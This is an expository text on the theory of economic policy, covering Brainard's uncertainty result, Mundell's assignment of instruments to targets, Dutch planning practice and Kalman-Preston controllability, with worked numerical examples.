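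Theil had an empirical reason to concentrate on uncertainty that only adds to the outcome. He examined the forecasts that the Dutch Central Planning Bureau made for 23 variables between 1949 and 1955, excluding 1952. The Bureau got the direction of change right in 88 per cent of cases, but on average it predicted only 70 per cent of the actual change. When researchers put the true values of the outside influences into the Bureau's equations, the forecasts improved substantially and most of the underestimation disappeared, though this test covered only 14 variables. Theil concluded that the Bureau's errors came mainly from its guesses about the outside influences and less from its multipliers.

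Theil then showed that the loss from such errors depends on the square of the forecasting error. If the Bureau underestimates every outside change by 30 per cent, the loss is 0.3², or 9 per cent, of the loss from assuming that nothing will change. He warned that this estimate was too favourable, because real forecasts do not miss every change by the same proportion, and a sufficiently erratic forecast is worse than assuming no change.

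He also showed that improving a single forecast can make policy worse. Suppose forecasters for the government that has only the interest rate wrongly expect 0.8 of extra demand from abroad and an improvement of 1 in the external balance. The first error raises the recommended interest rate by 0.49 and the second lowers it by the same amount, so the government still makes the correct cut of 0.73. If the forecasters then correct only the demand forecast, the recommended cut becomes 1.22.

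Theil's American commentators were less impressed with the forecasts. John Lehman and James Knowles, who worked for the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, replied in the same volume that the model had predicted about two-thirds of the turning points but had also predicted eight that never happened. They saw no reason to spend scarce funds on elaborate equations and recommended improving forecasts of the outside influences instead. Theil's evidence supports that recommendation.

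### When the multipliers are uncertain

Certainty equivalence fails when the policymaker does not know the strength of the instruments, because the uncertainty then grows with their use. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that the best policy in this situation differs significantly from the best policy under certainty. Suppose again that the target is 2. The multiplier now has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected loss, leaving out the unavoidable σ², is

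(2 − *x*)² + 0.25*x*²

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the variance the instrument adds, which grows with the square of the dose. At the full dose of 2, the average miss is zero but the variance is 1, so the expected loss is 1. The best dose is 1.6, which falls 0.4 short of the target on average and has an expected loss of 0.8. Doing nothing has a loss of 4.

The policymaker should work out the policy change that would be right if the multiplier were certain, then multiply it by 1/(1 + *v*²), where *v* is the standard deviation of the multiplier divided by its mean. Here *v* is 0.5 and the factor is 0.8. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, the factor is one half. In *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, Williams (2013) used this result to answer critics who thought the US Federal Reserve was doing too little about unemployment. A forecast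 in which inflation and unemployment return slowly to their targets does not prove that policy is too timid. But Williams stressed that uncertainty does not justify inaction, and the best responses in his estimated model were still strong. Don proved in 1983 that, with several targets and instruments, more uncertainty about the multipliers always makes the best policy less vigorous.

Under Tinbergen's rule, a single target needs only one instrument if the multipliers are known. Brainard also found that when they are uncertain, the policymaker should in general use all the instruments, even for one target. If the example had a second instrument, also with a mean multiplier of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its error were independent of the first one's, the best policy would set each at 0.89. The expected loss would fall from 0.8 to 0.44 because the errors partly cancel, as they do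 for an investor who spreads money over several shares. With *n* such instruments the loss is 4/(1 + 4*n*), or 0.31 for three and 0.10 for ten.

This gives some value to the instruments that Tobin had dismissed as virtually collinear. Ten ways of changing total demand cannot lower unemployment and inflation together, but they could make the effect on demand more predictable, though only if their errors are independent. That is different from the independence in Tinbergen's rule. If all ten are uncertain for the same reason, such as not knowing how much households will spend out of extra income, the expected loss stays at 0.8 however the government divides the dose among them.

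A policymaker with two instruments should sometimes use only one. Williams studied the Federal Reserve's two instruments at the time, the short-term interest rate and large-scale changes in its balance sheet. In his model, both affect output through the same channel, so the effects of balance sheet changes carry all the uncertainty of interest rate changes, plus some of their own. The central bank should therefore use only the interest rate until it reaches zero, and then use the balance sheet to provide part of the stimulus that further rate cuts would have provided.

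### How far the case for caution goes

Alan Blinder, by then a central banker, said Brainard's advice was to work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, he thought the principle extremely wise but admitted it was not robust.

Uncertainty about the multiplier can also call for a larger dose. The formula assumes that errors in the multiplier are unrelated to the outside influences. If the instrument instead tends to be strong in years when outside events depress the target, a larger dose also works as a hedge. In the simple example, if the standard deviation of *u* is 2 and its correlation with the multiplier is −0.6, the best dose is 2.08, slightly more than under certainty.

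Another exception concerns persistence, the extent to which missing the target this year carries over into the next. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* found that caution is right if the main doubt is about the strength of the instrument, but that a stronger response may be best if it is about persistence. A policymaker who does not know how long a rise in inflation will last has more reason to deal with it early.

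Brainard's analysis also requires a probability for each possible value of the multiplier. Martin notes that the policymaker may be unsure which variables belong in the model, and that methods designed for this deeper uncertainty tend to recommend more active policy. The problem is especially severe for new instruments. *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper on tools for protecting the financial system, observes that the two tools it considers had never been used, and that nobody can directly observe the stability they are supposed to protect. Many people conclude that a policymaker should use such tools cautiously, but Brainard's formula cannot be used to calculate how cautiously because there is no record from which to estimate *v*.

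Even for familiar instruments, economists rarely know *v*. The margins of error for an estimated multiplier are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the rest of the model were correct. They can also be too wide, because they leave out what economists know from other sources. Don suspects this is one reason governments do not adjust the strength of their policies to what they know about the multipliers. He thinks they are more likely to act on a feeling that "something must be done", on political strategy, or on the expected effect on public opinion.

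### Nobody can write down the loss function

Flexible targets require more information than fixed ones, since the policymaker must supply weights as well as desired values. Frisch and Tinbergen had disagreed on this point. Tinbergen's difficulty was that a welfare function for a whole society has to combine the interests of all its citizens, and somebody has to decide how much each counts.

Frisch's interviews with policymakers left him optimistic. In 1962 he wrote that he was convinced the problem could be solved "in an intelligent and cautious way", through repeated attempts in which officials and analysts worked together. Other economists have instead inferred the weights from policymakers' decisions. Don mentions two such studies, one of Norway's strategies for using up its oil reserves and one of a Dutch policy package. Both gave plausible results only when the analysis allowed for policymakers'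 dislike of risk.

Tinbergen's objection is stronger against a universal formula for welfare than against the use of weights. A government that fixes its targets and then drops one when it finds it cannot meet them all also judges their relative importance, but later and less openly. Svensson reported that economists had come to agree on the form of the loss function for central banks. They have not agreed on the weight for output, and much of the policy depends on that weight when two targets depend on one interest rate.

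### Trial and error in The Hague

By the mid-1950s, the Central Planning Bureau had about ninety employees and a model of 27 equations. It lacked only a loss function to calculate best policies by Theil's method. Half a century later, Don reported that mechanical optimisation of large models tends to give useless results. He once tried it on a simplified version of the Bureau's model, and the calculated best policy was to abolish employers' social security contributions and raise value-added tax by the same amount. This result came from a small inconsistency in the wage equation, which was harmless for small tax changes but which the optimisation procedure exploited fully.

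In 1987 a Dutch advisory council tried Frisch's proposal to choose the best physically possible outcome first, without equations for how people behave, and then look for policies to bring it about. The council found room for faster growth, lower unemployment and less environmental damage than the Bureau's analyses suggested, but it did not find policies that would achieve them.

In practice, the Bureau's method is closer to the one Tinbergen wanted to replace. Politicians propose a package of measures, economists estimate its effects, and the politicians revise the package. This avoids the long blind search that is the worst feature of trial and error, because each round gives information about which improvements are possible and what must be given up for them. It also gradually reveals the politicians' loss function. Politicians who cannot state their weights in advance can still say which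 of two outcomes they prefer, and an unwelcome result often reminds them of a target they had not mentioned. If a revision improves one target without appearing to worsen the others, Don advises the economist to look for a hidden trade-off.

Since 1986, the Bureau has assessed the programmes of political parties before general elections. In 2002, all seven parties in parliament asked to take part. Each party could revise its programme once after seeing the first results. Don reproduces a selection of five effects, and the environmentalist party GreenLeft and the conservative liberal VVD had opposite signs on all of them. GreenLeft did better on income distribution and the environment, and the VVD on growth and the budget balance, as one would expect from parties that are assessed with the same model but weight their goals differently. The exercise also forces parties to be clear about who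 controls what. For instance, they may not count on wages as an instrument unless they intend to change the law and take control of them.

New elections followed in January 2003, too soon for the Bureau to repeat the exercise. It emerged only about a week before the vote that one party had added up its budget cuts over four years, while others had listed only the cuts for the fourth year.

The Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats then tried to form a government and sent trial packages to the Bureau. They wanted a balanced budget by 2007 even if the economy did badly. The Netherlands had based its budgets on such a cautious scenario since 1994, a practical way of giving setbacks more weight than windfalls. The Bureau estimated that spending cuts and tax increases would lose on average about 40 per cent of their effect on the budget, because they would also shrink the economy. Some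 of the less harmful tax increases, particularly those affecting home-owners, were politically taboo. With the remaining instruments, the parties could not balance the budget without harming growth and employment or breaking other conditions they had set. They failed to agree on which targets to miss, and the talks collapsed almost three months after the election.

The Christian Democrats reached an agreement with two liberal parties in only about four weeks. When the Bureau published its assessment of the new programme, the opposition used the assessment to attack the coalition's priorities, and hardly anyone blamed the Bureau.

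## Which instrument should serve which target

The Dutch parties' trial packages moved many instruments at once. Few offices could carry out such a package alone, because in most countries parliament and the finance ministry decide on taxes and spending while the central bank sets the interest rate. A simpler arrangement is assignment, in which each instrument is used for one target. Whoever controls the instrument adjusts it until that target is met, which usually disturbs the other targets.

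In his 1962 article, Mundell asked whether a government that corrects one target after another will eventually reach them all. Tinbergen's rule concerns whether a solution exists and where it lies, but does not guarantee that this process will lead there. Mundell considered a country that has ruled out trade controls and changes in its exchange rate. The difficult case is unemployment combined with an external deficit, because a lower interest rate would help with unemployment and a higher one with the deficit. He advised raising the interest rate to reduce the deficit, and cutting taxes or increasing public spending to raise employment. For a country with inflation and an external surplus, he advised the opposite. He did not claim to be the first to suggest this, and cited the Dutch central bank's report for 1960 and noted that some countries had already tried the idea to a limited extent.

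### Two schedules

Mundell's argument rests on a graph with the interest rate on the horizontal axis and the government's budget surplus on the vertical axis. Every point is a setting of the two instruments. One line, the internal-balance schedule, joins all the settings that keep demand at the full-employment level. Another, the foreign-balance schedule, joins those at which the country's external payments balance. The government meets both targets only where the lines cross.

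Both lines slope downwards. A higher interest rate reduces demand, so the government has to run a smaller budget surplus to keep people in work. A higher interest rate also improves the external balance, which allows a smaller budget surplus.

The slopes can be compared by starting where the two schedules cross, raising the interest rate, and reducing the budget surplus until demand is back where it was. As with the joint steps in the model economy, only the inflow of foreign money then affects the external balance. If there were no inflow, the two schedules would be the same line. An inflow creates an external surplus, which the government must remove by reducing its budget surplus further, until extra imports use up the inflow. The foreign-balance schedule is therefore steeper if capital is at all mobile. The difference in slope grows with the mobility of capital. It is also larger in a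 country that imports little, because such a country needs a lot of extra spending to use up a given inflow.

The model economy gives the same result in numbers. For each point the interest rate rises, public spending has to rise by 1 to keep demand steady and by (0.3 + *k*)/0.3, or 2.67 when *k* = 0.5, to keep the external balance steady.

### Two authorities taking turns

Suppose the government of the model economy again wants to raise demand by 2 and improve the external balance by 1, with *k* = 0.5. Raising public spending by 5.2 and the interest rate by 3.2 points would achieve both, but nobody has worked this out. The finance ministry watches only demand, and the central bank only the external balance.

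The ministry first raises spending by 2, which puts demand on target. The extra imports leave the external balance 1.6 below target, so the central bank raises the interest rate by 2 points. That cancels all the demand the ministry has just added. The ministry raises spending by another 2, and the central bank then needs to raise the rate by only 0.75 points. From then on, each instrument's correction is 0.375 times its previous one, and spending approaches 5.2 and the interest rate 3.2.

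If the two authorities swap targets, the ministry cuts spending by 3.3, which brings the external balance to its target but leaves demand 5.3 too low. The central bank then cuts the interest rate by 5.3 points to restore demand. Imports recover, foreign lenders withdraw, and the external balance ends up 4.3 short, up from 1 at the start. From then on, each correction is 2.67 times the size of the last.

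| Round | Spending serves demand: spending, interest rate | Shortfall in demand | Spending serves the balance: spending, interest rate | Shortfall in the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | −3.3, −5.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4.0, 2.75 | 0.75 | −17.6, −19.6 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 4.75, 3.03 | 0.28 | −55.5, −57.5 | 30.3 |

No country would reach the third round of the reversed pairing. If the interest rate starts at 3 per cent, the central bank runs out of room to cut it in the first round. By then the country is already worse off than before it acted, as Mundell warned, even though each authority has moved its instrument in the direction that helps its own target.

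The result holds even if both authorities act at the same time, each using the previous round's figures. The right pairing then takes two rounds to achieve what it achieves in one when they take turns, and the reversed pairing still diverges, however cautiously they proceed.

Mundell thought that the pairing of instruments with targets matters less when a country has a recession with an external surplus, or inflation with a deficit, because both instruments then start off in the same direction under either pairing. The pairing still matters, because the direction of the misses does not show whether the interest rate should end up higher or lower. If the model economy needs demand to rise by 2 and the external balance to fall by 1, the interest rate should fall by 0.8 points. If the balance needs to fall by only 0.2, with the same rise in demand, the interest rate should rise by 0.8 points.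 In a recession with a deficit, however, spending and the interest rate must both go up. Mundell pointed out that a government could use this as a signal even if it did not want to pair instruments with targets.

### Own effects and cross effects

The two growth factors come from a short calculation that works for any model with two targets and two instruments. Write the model as

*X* = *ag* + *br*

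*B* = *cg* + *dr*

and let spending serve demand and the interest rate serve the balance. Then *a* and *d* are the own multipliers, the effects of each instrument on its own target, and *b* and *c* are the cross multipliers. Suppose spending is one unit above its correct level. This moves the balance by *c*, and the central bank changes the interest rate by −*c*/*d* to cancel the effect. Demand then moves by −*bc*/*d*, and the ministry responds by setting spending so that its error is

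*bc*/(*ad*)

times what it was a round earlier. The error shrinks if the product of the cross multipliers is smaller in size than the product of the own multipliers. Here the products are 0.3 and 0.8, which gives 0.375. Reversing the pairing makes own multipliers into cross multipliers, so the factor turns upside down and becomes 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. With two targets and two instruments, exactly one pairing converges unless the products are equal in size.

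Korkman (1980), in *Exchange Rate Policy, Employment and External Balance*, gives the condition an assignment must meet when authorities adjust continuously, in proportion to how far they are from their targets. If each instrument has a positive effect on its own target, the product of the own multipliers minus the product of the cross multipliers must be positive. This difference is the determinant, which only has to be nonzero for the two instruments to be independent (the rank condition).

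The process takes longer when *k* is smaller. In the model economy, each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.3/(0.3 + *k*). At *k* = 0.5, the authorities need three rounds to remove nine-tenths of an error. At *k* = 0.05 they need fifteen, and at *k* = 0 they never reduce it.

### Relative effect decides

Mundell's general advice, which he called the principle of effective market classification, was that each policy should serve the objectives on which it has "the most influence". This wording is misleading if read literally, because Mundell compares ratios in his explanation, and the French and Spanish summaries of his article refer to *relative* influence. Enders and Lapan (1979), in *The Assignment Problem and the Speed of Adjustment*, quoted the principle with "most direct effect" instead, which differs from both the most influence and the most relative influence.

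To see why the effect has to be relative, suppose that the interest rate in the model economy were ten times weaker:

*X* = *g* − 0.1*r*

*B* = −0.3*g* + 0.08*r*

Public spending now has the larger effect on both targets, but the factor is still 0.375, because the own multipliers multiply to 0.08 and the cross multipliers to 0.03. The central bank moves its rate ten times as far. On the literal reading, public spending should serve both targets and the interest rate neither. But measuring interest rates in tenths of a point would change the equations in the same way, and the choice of unit cannot affect which authority should look after which target.

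In the original model, spending moves demand 3.3 times as much as it moves the external balance. For the interest rate, the ratio is only 1.25. Korkman therefore says that spending has a comparative advantage with respect to demand. The term comes from trade theory, which holds that a country should specialise in what it is least bad at, even if its neighbour is better at making everything.

The ranking depends on the structure of the economy, and Mundell limited his conclusion accordingly. It could fail to apply to a country where a higher interest rate mainly discouraged house-building, which uses few imports, and foreign lenders hardly reacted. If each point on the rate improved the balance by only 0.15, the factor would be 0.3/0.15, and Mundell's pairing would double the errors every round. His result is also guaranteed only for two targets and two instruments. With three of each, there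 are six possible pairings, and comparing instruments two at a time no longer shows which pairings will work.

### Capital flows, lags and exchange rates

In the model economy, a higher interest rate attracts the same inflow every year for as long as the rate stays high. More plausibly, foreign lenders want to hold a certain amount of the country's bonds at each interest rate, so after a rise they buy until they hold the larger amount and then stop. Mundell knew of this problem but thought it would affect only the size of the policy changes, not which instrument should serve which target.

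Korkman notes an argument that the right pairing can change over time, because the country goes on paying interest on what it has borrowed. Suppose a one-point rise in the interest rate brings in 0.5 in the first year and nothing afterwards, and foreign lenders earn 5 per cent. From the second year, the country pays out 0.025 a year, so *k* falls from 0.5 to −0.025. The product of the own multipliers is then 0.275, slightly less than the product of the cross multipliers, 0.3, so the first year's pairing is no longer right. The central bank could keep money coming in only by raising the interest rate again every year.

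This is one example of a wider problem with lags. Korkman added a third variable to the standard analysis, such as wages, that responds slowly to the instruments and affects the targets. He found that pairing instruments with targets by their immediate effects is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability. The long-run multipliers have to satisfy the condition on own and cross products, and even that may not be enough if an instrument's immediate effect has the opposite sign to its long-run effect. A devaluation may reduce employment at first, because dearer imports immediately cut what wages can buy, while exporters need time to win new orders. An authority that devalues to create jobs would then see employment fall and devalue again. If wages eventually catch up so that a devaluation has no lasting effect on employment or the external balance, the authority could go on devaluing indefinitely.

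A more basic change came in the early 1970s, when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed and many large economies let their currencies float. A floating currency tends to move until payments balance, so the government has one fewer target. Many central banks have since aimed the interest rate at inflation, the kind of domestic target Mundell assigned to fiscal policy. This is consistent with his principle, because he derived that pairing for a country with a fixed exchange rate.

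A government that sets the exchange rate has a third instrument to assign. Many economists assumed that it should use the exchange rate to manage the external balance, since the exchange rate acts directly on exports and imports. Korkman applied the principle to this case and reached the opposite conclusion for economies that are open enough. Suppose residents spend 0.4 of each extra unit of income on imports and save 0.2. If a devaluation adds one unit to exports, income rises by 1/(0.4 + 0.2), or 1.67. Imports then rise by 0.67, so the external balance improves by only 0.33. One extra unit of public spending also raises income by 1.67, but it worsens the balance by 0.67. The devaluation changes income five times as much as it changes the balance, and public spending changes income two and a half times as much. The government should therefore use the exchange rate to manage employment and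 public spending to manage the external balance. In Korkman's model, this holds whenever there is unemployment and people spend more of any extra income on imports than they save.

Korkman himself found this "a bit startling". Under it, small countries would devalue in every slump, even with an external surplus, and so take demand away from their neighbours. His analysis of lags is a good reason not to act on it, because the early and late effects of a devaluation differ.

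He also doubted that the external balance belongs beside employment as a target for short-run policy. Unemployment does harm even when it is brief, whereas a country can cover a brief external deficit by drawing on reserves or borrowing. In the solution for the model economy, the external balance improves by 1 even though the trade balance worsens by 0.6, because the country attracts 1.6 of foreign money. Mundell conceded that his method might be desirable only in the short run if a government cared how its external balance was made up.

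### Pairing or deciding together

A single policymaker who held both instruments and knew the multipliers would set them to 5.2 and 3.2 at once. When the ministry and the central bank take turns, demand falls short by 2 in the first round, by 0.75 in the second and by 0.28 in the third. If each round lasts a year, the shortfalls eventually add up to 3.2 per cent of a year's national income.

The case for assignment is that policymakers need to know less. Enders and Lapan describe Mundell's fundamental problem as how a government should act when it does not know the parameters of its economy. In the model, each authority only has to watch its own target and adjust its instrument until it meets that target, so no one needs to know *k*.

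A single policymaker that re-solves the whole model every round must know the model at least roughly. Suppose the true *k* is 0.5, demand is already on target and only the external balance is off. A policymaker that believes *k* is 0.4 overcorrects, leaving a miss in the opposite direction that is a quarter of the original size, compared with 0.375 under assignment. If it believes *k* is 1, half the miss remains. If it believes *k* is 0.2, it overshoots and the miss grows by half every round. Joint decision is faster than assignment in this example if the estimate lies between about 0.36 and 0.8. Outside that range assignment is faster, provided the authorities have the right pairing. A policymaker that revised its estimate after the first miss would soon do better than either assignment or joint decision with a fixed estimate.

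Joint decision is better for a government that knows its multipliers reasonably well, and assignment is safer for one that knows only which instrument has the comparative advantage. Korkman was wary of replacing assignment with calculations of the best policies, because he thought that, with so little knowledge of the economy, they might raise more questions than they answered. He also gave a practical reason for assignment, that different authorities often control different instruments whether or not this is a good idea.

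In the example, separate authorities end up with exactly the policy that a single one would have chosen, but only if moving the instruments is costless. If each authority minimises its own squared miss plus the small cost used earlier, 0.01 times the square of its instrument, they settle on 5.0 of spending and 3.1 points of interest, with a total loss of 0.354. A single policymaker minimising the total would choose 4.7 and 2.8, with a loss of 0.338. When the ministry raises spending, it does not count the cost of the higher interest rate that the central bank then needs, and the central bank likewise ignores the ministry's costs.

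### Interest rates and financial stability

After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments added financial stability to their targets. This raised the question of whether central banks should use the interest rate to manage credit as well as inflation, or whether credit should have its own instrument.

Carrillo, Mendoza and colleagues (2017), in *Tight Money-Tight Credit*, tested the alternatives in a mathematical model of an economy with two defects. Firms change their prices only now and then, so inflation causes waste. Lenders have to pay to find out how a borrower's project has gone, so they charge firms more than the safe interest rate. The difference is called the spread. The model is based on US data for 1981 to 2010, and most of its numbers come from earlier studies. The disturbances are risk shocks, which are changes in how widely the results of business projects vary. When projects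 become riskier, more borrowers default, the spread widens and firms invest less.

The model has two possible instruments, the central bank's interest rate and a subsidy to lenders. A lower interest rate and a larger subsidy both narrow the spread. The interest rate is more powerful because it also acts directly on demand and inflation, but this also means it generally cannot keep both inflation and the spread on target. The subsidy is weaker but acts more specifically on the spread, so it has the same kind of comparative advantage there that spending has for demand in Mundell's case.

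The paper compared several policy rules, each with its responses set to the best possible strength. It measured the welfare loss under each rule as the permanent cut in consumption that would hurt households as much as the shocks do.

| Policy | Cost of shocks (% of consumption) | Response to inflation | Response to the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate responds to inflation | 6.49 | 1.75 | None |
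| Interest rate responds to inflation and the spread | 5.23 | 1.27 | 0.36 |
| Interest rate and subsidy, each authority pursuing its own aim | 4.15 | 2.12 | 1.69 |
| Interest rate and subsidy, best combination | 3.85 | 1.27 | 2.43 |

In the first two rows, the central bank has one instrument for two defects. Letting the interest rate respond to the spread as well as to inflation helps, but households still lose about 1.4 per cent of their consumption compared with having a separate instrument for each defect. They lose about 2.6 per cent if the interest rate ignores the spread.

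Poor coordination does much less harm. In the third row, the central bank minimises the variability of inflation and of its own interest rate, while the financial authority minimises the variability of the spread and of its own subsidy. Neither can do better given what the other does. The central bank responds too strongly to inflation and the financial authority too weakly to the spread, which is the combination the paper's title refers to. But the loss compared with the best combination is only 0.3 per cent. Even without cooperation, the economy keeps nearly nine-tenths of the gain from adding the second instrument. The published version, Carrillo, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), ranks these policies the same way.

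The usefulness of the second instrument depends on what disturbs the economy. When changes in productivity or public spending replaced the risk shocks, the subsidy's best response to the spread was zero. With changes in firms' profit margins, the best response was about as strong as with risk shocks.

The percentages do not apply directly to actual central banks. The model economy has no foreign trade or foreign lenders, and its solution method works best for moderate fluctuations, so it leaves out much of what happens in a financial crisis. The subsidy also responds to trouble after it has begun, whereas real financial authorities rely heavily on lending limits meant to prevent trouble. The paper lists this preventive role among the things its model lacks.

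If the two authorities agree to minimise the sum of their losses, weighted equally, the shortfall from the best combination drops from 0.3 per cent to 0.04 per cent. It drops to 0.01 per cent if the financial authority's aims get 77 per cent of the weight. The authorities need no agreement if the government gives both the aim of maximising household welfare. Each then chooses the strength of its own response separately, and the result is the best combination.

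## Reaching targets over time with fewer instruments

In the earlier example, the best option for a government with two targets and only the interest rate was a compromise that missed both, because it set the rate only once. Central banks, however, reset their rates many times a year, and each decision has lasting effects. If this year's interest rate changes next year's output, and next year's output changes inflation the year after, a central bank can use successive settings of one instrument to reach two targets that would otherwise require two instruments.

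The model economy of demand and the external balance cannot show this, because both targets there depend only on the current settings. Take instead an economy with two other equations, in which *y* is output, *p* is inflation and *r* is the interest rate:

*y*(*t*+1) = 0.8*y*(*t*) − *r*(*t*)

*p*(*t*+1) = *p*(*t*) + 0.5*y*(*t*)

Output and inflation are measured as deviations from their targets, the interest rate is measured as a deviation from its normal level, and *t* counts years. The numbers are invented. Four-fifths of any gap in output lasts into the next year, and each extra point on the interest rate lowers next year's output by 1 per cent. Inflation stays the same if output is on target, and rises by half a point the following year if output is 1 per cent above target.

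Suppose output is on target but inflation is 2 points too high. The central bank raises the interest rate by 4 points for a year and then cuts it to 3.2 points below normal:

| Year | Output | Inflation | Interest rate set that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | −4 | 2 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From year 2 the bank can leave the rate at its normal level and continue to meet both targets. It has hit two targets with one instrument, but it caused a recession in doing so. In year 1 the policy would look like a complete failure, since output has fallen by 4 per cent and inflation has not moved.

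The bank can also go more slowly. If it raises the rate by 1 point, then keeps it 0.2 above normal for three years before cutting it to 0.8 below, output stays at −1 for four years and inflation falls by half a point a year until it reaches its target in year 5. The total loss of output is 4 per cent of a year's output on either route. But a loss function that gives equal weight to the squared misses in output and inflation totals 20 from year 1 onwards on the quick route and 11.5 on the slow one. The quick route may also be impossible, because with a normal rate of 3 per cent it requires a rate slightly below zero in year 1.

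### Kalman's condition

The general form of such a model is

*z*(*t*+1) = *Az*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)

Here *z* is the state, a list of everything about the present that matters for the future, and *u* is the list of instruments. The matrix *A* describes how the state in one period affects the state in the next, and *B* (no longer the external balance) contains the effects of the instruments after one period. In the example, the state consists of output and inflation, and *A* has the rows (0.8, 0) and (0.5, 1). *B* is the column (−1, 0) because the interest rate affects output within a year and inflation only later.

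Applying the equation twice gives

*z*(2) = *A*²*z*(0) + *ABu*(0) + *Bu*(1)

and after *T* periods

*z*(*T*) = *A*ᵀ*z*(0) + *Bu*(*T*−1) + *ABu*(*T*−2) + … + *A*ᵀ⁻¹*Bu*(0)

where the raised T is the number of periods. The first term is what would happen if nobody touched the instruments. The others have the same form as Tinbergen's static problem, with this year's interest rate and next year's as two separate instruments. The static rank condition therefore carries over. A policymaker can bring the system from any state to any other exactly when the matrix

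[*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*]

has rank *n*, the number of variables in the state. Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born American engineer, established this condition around 1960. The list can stop at *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B* because, by a theorem of matrix algebra (Cayley–Hamilton), *A*ⁿ is a weighted sum of the lower powers of *A*. A direction that the instruments have not opened up within *n* periods stays closed for good.

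In the example, *AB* is the column (−0.8, −0.5). It points in a different direction from *B*, which is (−1, 0), so the rank is 2 and two years are enough to reach any combination of output and inflation. If output and inflation did not depend on their values the year before, *A* would be zero and only *B* would remain in the list. Kalman's condition would then be the same as Tinbergen's static one, and extra years would not make more combinations reachable.

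Modern macroeconomic models pass the test too. In *Hopf Bifurcation from New-Keynesian Taylor Rule to Ramsey Optimal Policy*, Chatelain and Ralf (2020) applied the test to the standard model that central banks use, with output and inflation as targets and the interest rate as the only instrument. The rank is 2, so the bank can steer both targets, if households change their spending when the interest rate changes and output affects inflation. If output doesn't affect inflation, the rank is 1 and the bank can steer only output. If households don't respond to the interest rate, the bank can steer neither.

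A weak link between output and inflation causes the same trouble as nearly collinear instruments. If each per cent of output moved inflation by 0.05 points instead of 0.5, the rank would still be 2. But the central bank would have to raise the interest rate by 40 points and reduce output by 40 per cent to bring inflation down by 2 points in two years.

### Preston's generalisation

Economists had studied policy over time since the 1950s, but mostly with one target and one instrument, where the question of whether a suitable policy exists hardly arises. It does arise with several targets, and one critic, Culbertson, doubted that Tinbergen's framework clearly applied to dynamic analysis. Preston set out to prove him wrong in a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *Controllability and Optimality in Economic Stabilisation Theory* (1972). An article, *A Dynamic Generalization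 of Tinbergen's Theory of Policy*, followed in 1974.

Preston used Kalman's condition as the dynamic counterpart of Tinbergen's. If there are as many independent instruments as state variables, *B* alone has full rank, so a government that passes the static test also passes the dynamic one. With fewer instruments, the result also depends on how the economy's current state affects its later state. Preston's example was a government pursuing internal and external balance with a single instrument that acts directly on only one of them. The government can still steer both if that target affects the other, even if the economy would drift away from equilibrium by itself. It does this by setting the instrument at one level and switching to another at the right moment.

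The targets do not even have to be linked. Suppose a central bank serves two regions that do not trade with each other, and each point on the interest rate lowers next year's output by 1 per cent in both. If 80 per cent of an output gap persists into the next year in the north and 50 per cent in the south, *B* is (−1, −1) and *AB* is (−0.8, −0.5), so the rank is 2. When output is 1 per cent above target in the north and on target in the south, the bank can raise the rate to 2.13 points above normal for a year and then cut it to 1.07 points below normal for the next. Both regions are on target after two years. In the year between, output is 1.33 per cent below target in the north and 2.13 per cent below target in the south, even though the south started on target.

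This stops working if 80 per cent of a gap persists in both regions. *AB* is then 0.8 times *B*, the rank is 1, and the difference between north and south shrinks by a fifth each year whatever the bank does. Preston took the general version from Kalman, Ho and Narendra. A single instrument is enough if it acts on every independent component of the economy's motion and no two unconnected components fade at the same rate. Where the condition fails, a gap in the part the instrument can't reach will close in time without help if that part is stable, but will get worse however long the government tries if it is unstable.

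Preston also considered a government that has enough instruments for a static solution but does not want to keep adjusting them all. It can set most of them once, to fix where the economy should settle, and use one or two to correct deviations. Governments do something similar when parliament passes a budget once a year and the central bank adjusts the interest rate in between.

### Reaching a state and holding it

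In the first example, the central bank could stop once output and inflation were both on target, because the economy can stay in that state. Suppose the government wants output to be 1 per cent higher, with inflation still on target. Kalman's condition covers this state too, and the bank can reach it in two years by setting the rate at 4 and then at −4.2. But the bank cannot keep the economy there, because to hold output at 1 it has to keep the interest rate 0.2 below normal, and inflation then rises by 0.5 points every year.

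A policymaker can hold a state *z* only if some constant setting *u* satisfies

*z* = *Az* + *Bu*

In the example, the bank can hold the economy in place only if output is exactly on target, though inflation can be at any level. So the bank can reach every combination of output and inflation, but it can hold only those that lie on a line. In any system that meets Kalman's condition, the set of states that can be held has as many dimensions as there are independent instruments, so Tinbergen's count still applies to where the economy can stay.

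Preston allowed for this by separating the choice of an equilibrium from the problem of reaching it. The government chooses the equilibrium first, and with too few instruments it has to compromise between its aims. Preston's dynamic policy then brings the economy to that equilibrium. So the result that one instrument can control two targets doesn't mean that it can fully achieve both aims.

*Controllability and the theory of economic policy: A critical view* (Nyberg and Viotti, 1978) questioned the usefulness of dynamic controllability, and much of the argument that followed was about the value of reaching a state that a government cannot hold. *Issues in Controllability and the Theory of Economic Policy* (Buiter and Gersovitz, 1981) defended the concept with four propositions: dynamic controllability is central to stabilisation policy; reaching a target state may be of interest even if the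 government cannot maintain it; the concept is especially useful for "historical" models; and the conditions for every kind of dynamic controllability are weaker than Tinbergen's.

The case for the first proposition is strong. Shocks hit an economy all the time, so a central bank needs a rule for responding to them more than it needs a single plan. If a system meets Kalman's condition, some rule will make deviations die out as fast as the policymaker likes. In the example, the rule *r* = 1.8*y* + 2*p* removes any deviation in two years and produces exactly the settings of 4 and −3.2. The gentler rule *r* = 0.8*y* + 0.5*p* raises the rate by only 1 point at first and lets the deviations fade gradually. Neither rule requires the bank to hold the economy in a state other than the resting point.

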